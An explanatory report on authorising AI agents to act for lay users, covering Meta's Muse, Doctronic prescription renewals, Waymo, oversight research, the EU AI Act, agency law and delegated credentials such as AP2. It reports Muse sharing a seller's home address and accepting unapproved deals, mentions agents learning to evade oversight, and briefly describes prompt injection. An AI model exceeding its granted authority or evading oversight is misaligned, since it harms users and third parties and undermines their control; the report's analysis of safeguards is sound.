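# Authorising AI agents to take consequential actions for users who cannot supervise them

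## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone who cannot check it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as payments, bookings or prescriptions. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answer, an agent takes the action itself. By late 2026 companies were offering agents to the general public on a large scale, and many users had neither the training nor the time to check the agents' work. These agents range from errand-runners to prescription services and taxis.

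Meta released Muse, a personal agent for errands, in September 2026. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that anyone can use it, "no technical experience required". By November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account confirming that Robb was there.

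In Utah, an AI chatbot called Doctronic renews patients' existing prescriptions. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The software then looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and either sends a renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Doctors were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

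Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs driverless taxis. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that it sells more than 500,000 rides a week and that, in eight US areas, passengers as young as 13 may travel without an adult if a parent or guardian agrees. Passengers may not touch the controls, and FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* notes that no one may sit in the driver's seat.

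The seller, the patient and the passenger are all lay users. A lay user is someone with no training in supervising the agent that acts for them or in the field it acts in. Whether someone is a lay user depends on the particular agent and has little to do with intelligence or general education. A cardiologist riding in a Waymo is a lay user, and Robb's familiarity with gadgets did not help him foresee what Muse would do with his address.

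All three services also take consequential actions, meaning actions that can cause serious loss, have legal effect, affect other people or are hard to undo. Even selling an inexpensive keyboard qualifies, because it involves an agreement with a stranger, and nobody can take back an address once the stranger has it. Letting an agent read something can also be irreversible. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that a user can withdraw an agent's access later but cannot take back the data it has already seen. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of the law. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and the paper argues that an agent's legal position depends much more on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect than on its internal design.

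### How an agent works

Muse and most agents like it are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model alone can only produce text, so to make an agent, engineers connect it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as new text. The model then writes its next request. This loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished or the software stops it.

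Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel near a particular hospital for under £150 a night. The agent might plan to find the hospital's address, search for rooms, compare them and book one. The search returns two rooms within budget, and the cheaper one is non-refundable. The agent picks it, fills in the form, pays and forwards the receipt. The user wrote one sentence and may never have thought about refunds, which could matter a lot if, for example, an operation is moved to another week.

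Nannini and colleagues list five features of such systems. An agent splits a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools, works through intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the forum in which four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services, draws the boundary slightly differently. Under its definition, an agent must use the information it retrieves in a cycle of planning and acting; retrieval alone is not enough, since many chatbots can search the web. The forum also counts some systems with no language model as agents. By that broader definition, a driverless taxi is the same kind of system as Muse, though it works with cameras, other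 sensors, steering and brakes instead of search results and emails.

The loop makes an agent hard to follow. The DRCF gives the example of an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously. Muse also keeps working after the user has closed the app. In March 2026 the DRCF wrote that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Six months later, Muse went on sale to the public with the promise that it would advance a user's goals on its own.

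Designers can build stops into the agent's loop. At a confirmation, the agent waits for the user to approve an action. At an escalation, it hands the case to a qualified human, as Doctronic does when a request needs more attention. Between stops, the agent chooses how to pursue the goal the user has set. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the freedom to choose the goal "goal autonomy" and the freedom to choose the means "solution autonomy". They trace the unpredictability of agents to solution autonomy.

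Robb's case fits that account. He wanted to sell a keyboard, and the agent pursued that goal. He had given Muse an "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile but expected it to ask before it accepted offers or shared personal details, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of the Associated Press report. More precise instructions would have helped him, but they don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. Mediafax also reports a case in which Muse proposed a price $100 below the user's stated minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

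Reed and colleagues think the comparison between an agent and a new employee fails, although both choose how to do a task and both make mistakes. An agent does not reach decisions the way a person does, and its tolerance for risk may differ from the user's without anyone being able to tell. Its explanations are also unreliable, because a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not match what led to the action. This last problem probably hurts lay users most. Someone who cannot judge the work directly will naturally ask why it was done that way, and the answer may be of very little use.

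Agents differ enormously in how freely they can choose their means. August AI, a newer prescription service in Utah, may authorise refills of 30, 60 or 90 days for stable adults who already take a non-controlled maintenance medicine. It may not start a treatment or change a dose, according to law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An assessor could list nearly everything such an agent might do, but nobody could do the same for Muse, which can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate.

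### Who stands behind an agent

A lay user deals with one app, but several parties have shaped what it does. Reed and colleagues describe a chain from the organisation that trains the model to the person who feels the effects.

| Party | Role | What it knows | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Builds the underlying model | The model's limits and known faults, but not every use to which others will put it | The model's design and training |
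| Deployer | Turns the model into a service and offers it to users | The setting and the customers, but often less about the model | The agent's tools, limits and stops |
| User | Sets the agent a goal | Their own aims and circumstances | The goal and the access they grant |
| Affected third party | Feels the effects without having taken part | Possibly not even that an agent is involved | Usually nothing |

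One company can fill more than one role. Meta, for example, both builds the model inside Muse and runs the service. In other cases, separate firms fill the roles, and several deployers may adapt the same model in turn. The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. Under the Act, the maker of an AI system is its "provider" and the organisation that uses it is its "deployer", so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model will usually count as a provider.

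No party in the chain sees the whole system. Developers and deployers may withhold what they know for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Reed and colleagues add that some risks come from how components interact and appear only in use. The keyboard sale seems to be an example. Robb's address was already in his pickup details on Marketplace, where it did no harm until he connected an agent that could answer strangers and had standing permission to do so.

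Reed and colleagues write mainly about regulated firms, such as banks, that use AI in their business. They argue that even these firms may lack the knowledge and control that regulators expect of them. The argument applies with more force to lay users, such as someone renewing a blood-pressure prescription through a chat window, because they don't have a bank's compliance staff or its power to demand documents from suppliers.

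Third parties are in an even worse position, because they never chose the agent. They include the pedestrian in front of the taxi and the buyer on Robb's doorstep. Mediafax also mentions friends and relatives whose messages an agent reads because it has access to the user's inbox. A user can accept a risk for themselves, but it is much less clear that they can accept one on behalf of these people.

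### Permission, certification, authorisation and liability

When people say that an agent "is allowed" to do something, they may mean any of four things. These need to be kept separate because each concerns a different question.

- **Permission:** what has the user let the agent do in their name?
- **Certification:** has an assessor found that the system meets a stated standard?
- **Authorisation:** has a public authority allowed this system or firm to perform this kind of action?
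- **Liability:** who must pay or answer for the harm if the action goes wrong?

A user delegates to an agent by giving it permission to act in their name within stated limits. Robb delegated the sale to Muse, and his "always allow" setting gave Muse this permission, but the setting was not evidence that Muse could sell things competently.

A patient's permission has even less effect when an AI prescribes, because US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Doctronic could launch because Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority temporarily and conditionally suspends certain rules for a named firm. Holland & Knight explain that state officials sign agreements not to enforce particular laws against a firm while it tests its service.

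Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He is half right, because a doctor's licence combines two of the notions above: examiners have found the doctor competent, and the state lets the doctor prescribe. Utah's agreements give the authorisation without a prior finding of competence. The pilots are meant to produce some of the missing evidence, though, and Origo reports that officials may grant more independence only if results from the earlier stages justify it.

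The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for driverless vehicles and their operators. It includes what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test for the vehicle, which comes before general use. This works partly because driving is a single activity that examiners can define and test, whereas general-purpose agents have no obvious equivalent.

Authorisation and certification do not settle who pays when a system injures someone or a user is bound by a deal they never wanted. The UN's model law on automated contracting, a template that countries may adopt, makes the user of a contracting system responsible for its transactions, except where the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under such a rule, a seller in Robb's position could be held to a bad price unless it was suspiciously low.

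### The missing operator

Most rules for risky tools assume a competent operator who knows the tool's dangers, watches it work and can stop it. Drivers and doctors need licences for this reason. UK financial regulation similarly makes named senior managers answerable for what their firms do. According to Reed and colleagues, such regimes assume that humans both know the risk and control it.

Supervising an agent means watching it closely enough to notice an error, understand it and stop it in time. Lay users of agents do not supervise in this sense, and in each of the three cases a different step fails. Robb did not notice the error because the agent acted while he was not looking. A patient can read every word of a renewal and still not understand that two of the medicines interact badly. A passenger may see that the taxi is heading for trouble, but the rules forbid them to take the wheel.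 Waymo sends the parents of teenage riders a link to follow the trip live, but the link gives them no way to brake.

People have always relied on work they cannot check. Patients do not audit their surgeons, but the law requires surgeons to be trained and can take away their licences. Lifts have no operator, but they do only a handful of fixed things, and an inspector can test them all. An AI agent that chooses its own means offers neither safeguard, because no licensed person is doing the work and there may be no complete list of behaviours to inspect.

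The DRCF insists that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. Reed and colleagues accept that regulated firms can remain responsible, but doubt that rules will keep working if they depend on humans foreseeing what an agent will do. These positions are compatible, because the law can make a party responsible for harm that it may have no means of preventing.

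The operator's task therefore has to move to someone or something else, and the three services have each moved it differently. Waymo has transferred all of it from the passenger to its own software and staff. Meta leaves much of it with the user, who chooses what Muse can reach and confirms sensitive actions, and adds a second program that must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Doctronic relies on external overseers, people other than the user who monitor the agent. Its doctors review each renewal, but the company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Someone or something else would then have to do the doctors' part of the work.

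## What it takes to supervise an agent

To catch a mistake in one of Doctronic's renewals, the doctor reviewing it has to notice that something is wrong, know what the right prescription would be, be able to stop the renewal in time, and keep paying attention after a long run of renewals with no mistakes.

Training helps most with knowing what is right. Professionals also tend to have the power to delay a case. It is much less clear that training helps people notice errors or stay alert, and much of the evidence that it doesn't comes from studies of professionals.

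### Noticing an error and knowing what right would look like

A user needs no training to object when an agent books a flight to the wrong city. Errors in work that looks finished are harder to spot, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder. The researchers gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had warned all participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

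Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. The rate was 17% among self-rated beginners, 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but skill in the field does seem to help. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, which suggests that lay users may not learn to supervise agents simply by using them. Even the beginners could read a simple program, so lay users would probably have done worse.

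Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed in faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A safeguard that relies on users to feel unsure and ask for help would probably have missed most of these cases.

The same thing happens outside coding, with ordinary errands. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use a web-browsing agent for jobs such as adding a pizza to a shopping cart and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One of nine attempts at the pizza order failed, as did ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium sum. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participants could have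 worked out the right answers themselves without professional knowledge, but they had no reason to check.

The same team then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A further group of 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had approached the task reasonably.

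Psychologists call the missing skill appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reducing one can easily increase the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct three times out of four. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one version of the interface, they followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% of the correct advice and overrode 35% of the wrong advice. The second version led people to follow the AI more often, but they were no better at telling when its advice was correct.

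### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to a machine's output and check less themselves. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes two ways this causes errors. People fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they follow the machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so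 these results do not predict error rates with a real product, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given error-free recommendations, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The comparison group had good AI advice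 rather than none, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

Medical research suggests that lay users are more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and people defer more when output is harder to verify. A patient renewing a prescription has less medical training than a junior trainee and almost no way to verify the result.

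*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides direct evidence on the general public. In its five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen so that the AI model would almost always get them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones improved accuracy somewhat, but those with AI still hardly ever declined.

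Answering film trivia with rigged advice is very different from making a bank transfer, and it is often sensible to trust a tool that is usually right. Still, lay users most need to be able to say "I don't know", because that is when a sensible person asks a pharmacist or leaves the money where it is.

Lay people only partly follow AI advice, though. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI and could revise their choice. About 81% revised it, but only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. Participants gave a lot of weight to their own first choice.

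Much of this may be because the pension savers had made a decision before they saw the advice. Green cites evidence that prompting people to decide first improves how they work with algorithms. People who use an agent usually skip that step. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel, for example, hasn't chosen one themselves to compare with the agent's choice. The experiment also used two defensible recommendations rather than a planted error, so it cannot show how well the savers would have caught a mistake.

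### Stopping the agent in time

A user who notices an error also needs a working control and enough time to use it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it in real time and review the result afterwards. Developers can rely heavily on reviewing the result because they can usually discard bad code before anyone runs it. For a consequential action, review afterwards often comes too late. Robb could read the full conversation with his buyer, but the buyer already had his address.

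That leaves a lay user with limits, planning and live monitoring. Live monitoring is unlikely to work with an agent that acts almost instantly, and it defeats the purpose of handing over the task. Checking takes considerable time even when the work isn't changing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The developers in Dhanorkar's study saved time with shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Anyone relying on those shortcuts would have missed the kind of hidden defect used in that experiment.

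Professionals can stop an agent largely because the organisation around them gives them the power to. At Doctronic, a renewal waits until the company's doctor approves it, because the company has arranged the work that way. A lay user can stop only the actions the deployer lets them stop, mostly through confirmations.

### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks for approval many times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes, people stop reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent, reports the largest measurements of this approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence because most of the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session,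 replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked with code and were not lay users. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was arguing for replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. But developers seem relaxed about their own files too. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

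Users pay closer attention to some requests than to others. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39% of the time. Users can tell whether a plan matches what they want, and they are asked to review plans less often. Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. This is reasonable if they know their field well enough to recognise what is unusual.

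People pay more attention after an agent visibly fails, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, users will pay less attention as agents improve, because they will go longer between failures.

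Approval fatigue is already changing products for people who don't write code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would use the automated check by default for subscribers on several plans, instead of asking them to approve each action.

### Which roles a lay user can fill

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same model could be set to request approval before every click or never. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each with a different role for the user, and each role makes different demands on someone without training.

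| User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls | What a lay user would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Helps when asked | The plan and every action | Knowledge of how to do the task |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any point | Enough skill to take over |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for input | Gives feedback and requests changes | Clear wishes, and sometimes expertise |
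| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses | The ability to judge a single action, often from a short description |
| Observer | Does everything | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The ability to recognise an emergency |

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that takes expertise, and the approver level for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. This advice is hard for lay users to follow. A patient renewing a heart medicine faces high stakes but cannot operate a prescribing system without knowing how to prescribe. Collaborating raises the same difficulty whenever the patient has to take over. Lay users can click "approve", but the studies above suggest that the click is weak evidence that they have judged the action. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at the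 approver level, along with how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

The consultant role suits a lay user best, but only partly. Patients can say which medicines they take and whether they have felt dizzy, and Robb could say what he wanted for his keyboard and whether he was willing to give out his address. But lay users cannot supply the professional knowledge that an agent might also ask for.

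Waymo's passengers are close to being observers. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow an exception where the user's involvement would make the result worse, as it might well if a passenger grabbed the wheel of a moving taxi. Because the passenger adds almost nothing to safety, the case for the observer role depends on the quality of the system and its outside monitoring.

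Feng and colleagues also propose testing an agent's level by starting with no human help and adding help until the agent succeeds often enough. The result would depend on who was helping. An agent that passes with occasional advice from an engineer might fail with the same amount of advice from a member of the public.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm when the overseers are not up to the job. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

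1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a human oversees them.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. The requirement reassures people anyway, so governments adopt flawed systems that they should have fixed or rejected.
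4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer, who had little say in how the system works or whether to use it.

He concludes that lawmakers should stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard.

One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false match by a facial recognition system. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't excuse the officers, but he holds the people who chose and supplied the system more responsible.

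Green writes about officials, but he notes that much of his analysis applies outside government. A confirmation button in a consumer agent can have the same effect. It makes the product look safe to buy, and the deployer can point out afterwards that the user pressed it. The user may then take the blame as overseer and also suffer the loss.

Defenders of oversight could reply that it can be improved. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial with 72 doctors, half of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Green accepts that some improvement is likely but doubts that it can be enough. He argues that institutions adopt algorithms because they are more accurate than people, then ask people to check them,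 which is harder than making the original decision. The trial doesn't fully answer this objection. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so much of the extra checking was automated, and the doctors could draw on medical knowledge when a recommendation was rated red.

A better reply is that users know their own wishes better than any expert. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as the agent worked, and they expect user review to remain important even as models improve. No specialist could have told Muse whether Robb would rather wait a week for a higher offer. This limits Green's second premise, since a lay user can judge whether a plan suits them. But knowing their own wishes doesn't help users judge the parts of the task that have little to do with preference, such as whether two medicines interact.

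Unlike the defendants and welfare claimants in Green's cases, who had an algorithm imposed on them, an adult who installs Muse chooses to take a risk with their own affairs. This weakens the comparison, but only slightly if the confirmation button helped make the risk seem small.

Green also opposes removing human oversight and letting algorithms run alone. A reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands is still better than no check, provided that nobody relies on the reviewer to stop the rest. He would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Applied to consumer agents, this would mean that a deployer could not count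 a confirmation as a safeguard until it had shown that ordinary users catch errors with it. Anthropic's own confirmations failed when the company ran roughly this test on them.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under the article, the overseer should also remain aware of automation bias, although training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from it.

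Article 26 requires the deployer, as the Act defines the term, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that screens job applicants with AI, for instance, must find someone who has all three.

The Act's definition of a deployer, however, excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so private users have no duty to find a competent overseer. This exclusion is reasonable, since few people would want a law that required them to take a course before using an app at home. A company that uses the system itself to serve customers may count as the deployer and have to provide an overseer. If the company only supplies an agent for people to run themselves, the provider must still design a high-risk system for effective oversight, but Article 26 does not require anyone to make sure that the user is capable of overseeing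 the agent.

The oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will not apply to many consumer agents. Nannini and colleagues class agents used for recruitment or for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. An ordinary customer service agent that processes refunds is mainly subject to the Act's transparency duties, along with other laws such as data protection law.

Nannini and colleagues argue that, for high-risk agents, any technical standard for Article 14 will have to address the gap in oversight when a system takes many steps alone. They also warn that agents trained with reinforcement learning may learn to evade oversight. The relevant standard was still a confidential draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

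## What a user's own permission can and cannot authorise

A user who cannot supervise an agent can still decide in advance what it may do in their name. People have delegated to other people in this way for centuries, and agency law governs the practice. It calls the person who delegates the principal and whoever acts for them the agent.

### Agency law

Agency law determines when a deal made by an agent binds the principal. Much depends on what authority the agent had.

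An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told them to do and whatever they can reasonably take the instruction to include. Someone asked to post a friend's parcel may buy the stamps with the friend's money. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Suppose a restaurant owner has let the manager order wine for years and then privately tells the manager to stop. A wine merchant who doesn't know about the change can still make the owner pay for the next order.

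If the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, the deal does not bind the principal unless the principal later accepts it. The outsider can usually claim against the agent, because anyone who acts for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If the principal has to pay because the agent had apparent authority, the principal can usually claim against the agent for disobeying instructions. A human agent who exceeds their authority may therefore end up paying in either case.

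An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, because a legal agent has to be a person or an organisation that can agree to act, owe the principal loyalty and answer in court. Muse has no money of its own, and nobody can sue it. US law has generally treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, software can form a binding contract as long as its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The UN's model law on automated contracting also starts by attributing the software's actions to a person, with an exception for errors that the other side should have noticed.

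Attribution works well for a standing order, which pays exactly what the customer set up. It works less well when software chooses its own means, because the law may then attribute to users a choice they never thought about. It also leaves no human agent to hold responsible for disobeying the user. The company that runs the AI agent is the obvious one to hold responsible instead, but the law on that is unsettled.

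### A flight for the wrong day

Suppose a woman in Boston has to be in Chicago for a wedding on Saturday 12 December. On Monday she asks her AI agent for present ideas and mentions where and when the wedding is. On Tuesday she types "book me a flight under $400". A Friday flight costs $390, but the agent uses her stored card to buy a non-refundable ticket for a $310 flight on Sunday.

Taken alone, her permission covers any flight in the world under $400. But the agent could only have learned that the destination was Chicago from Monday's conversation, which also included the date. A human assistant who had heard both the permission and that conversation would not have had actual authority to buy the Sunday ticket, because no reasonable assistant would think she wanted it. The airline, however, received an ordinary booking with a valid card in the passenger's name, so it has a strong case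 for holding her to the ticket, whether a court borrows the idea of apparent authority or treats the agent's click as hers.

She clearly intended to arrive before the wedding, but her intention about refunds is unclear. She had never thought about them and might well have accepted a non-refundable ticket for Friday. Users cannot fill every gap like this in advance. A law firm's alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of the user's requirements but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

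Proving any of this may be the hardest part. The airline can show the booking and the bank can show the payment, but the two conversations are probably on the deployer's servers. A separate article on Mondaq calls purchases like this "misauthorized". The customer did delegate something, the agent was genuine and the merchant may have acted in good faith, but the result falls outside what the customer expected. The article predicts that many of these disputes will depend on the quality of each party's records. This puts a lay user at a disadvantage, because the company she is most likely to blame holds her best evidence.

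### Credentials that carry limits

How much anyone can prove depends partly on how the user gave permission. Handing over a password is the crudest way. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that a bank's systems cannot distinguish a customer from an agent using the customer's password. The agent gets all of the customer's powers and leaves no separate record.

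*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends that agents act openly on the user's behalf instead. The agent would give the service an access token instead of a password, and the token would name both the user and the agent. Anyone who checked the records later could see which of them had acted.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and lists what it may do.

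To let an agent book a flight, South and colleagues would store the user's card details securely with the booking service, which would also enforce a spending limit. The alternative, typing the card number into the chat and asking the model to stay within budget, works only if the model is reliable and nobody tricks it. They would also give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that it could not use work documents to fill in a personal form.

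When an agent passes part of its task to another agent, it must also pass on the permission to do it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a principle called scope attenuation, under which each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it. An agent with $400 to spend on flights could give a second agent $200 to spend with one airline, but not $500. But services have no shared vocabulary for comparing such limits, so software cannot reliably catch a handover that breaks the rule.

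Withdrawing a permission may not end an agent's access. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, in which people can share an agent and the agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant remains valid. This makes sense for a team, but a lay user who had connected an agent in two ways might withdraw one permission and wrongly believe that the agent had lost access.

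A good credential shows who gave permission, to which agent and within what limits, but those limits may leave out something the user cared about. The Boston traveller's credential might allow flights up to $400, and the Sunday ticket would comply. South and colleagues also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into precise rules. That would help if the rules included the date, but the software could misread the instruction when writing the rules, just as the agent did when booking.

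### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. An agent using AP2 needs a signed digital document, called a mandate, for each task instead of relying on a general permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

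If the user is present, they see the final cart and approve it. If the user wants the agent to buy something while they are away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which list the conditions that a purchase must meet.
2. A separate screen shows these conditions to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
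3. The agent shops, and the merchant signs the cart it has put together.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that particular cart and presents them with the open ones.
5. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the conditions, and they issue signed receipts.

The payment mandate also contains a digital fingerprint of the cart, so someone who stole the mandate could not use it to pay for something else.

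AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a product page. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses the checks to limit the damage. This suits lay users because it doesn't depend on them noticing an attack.

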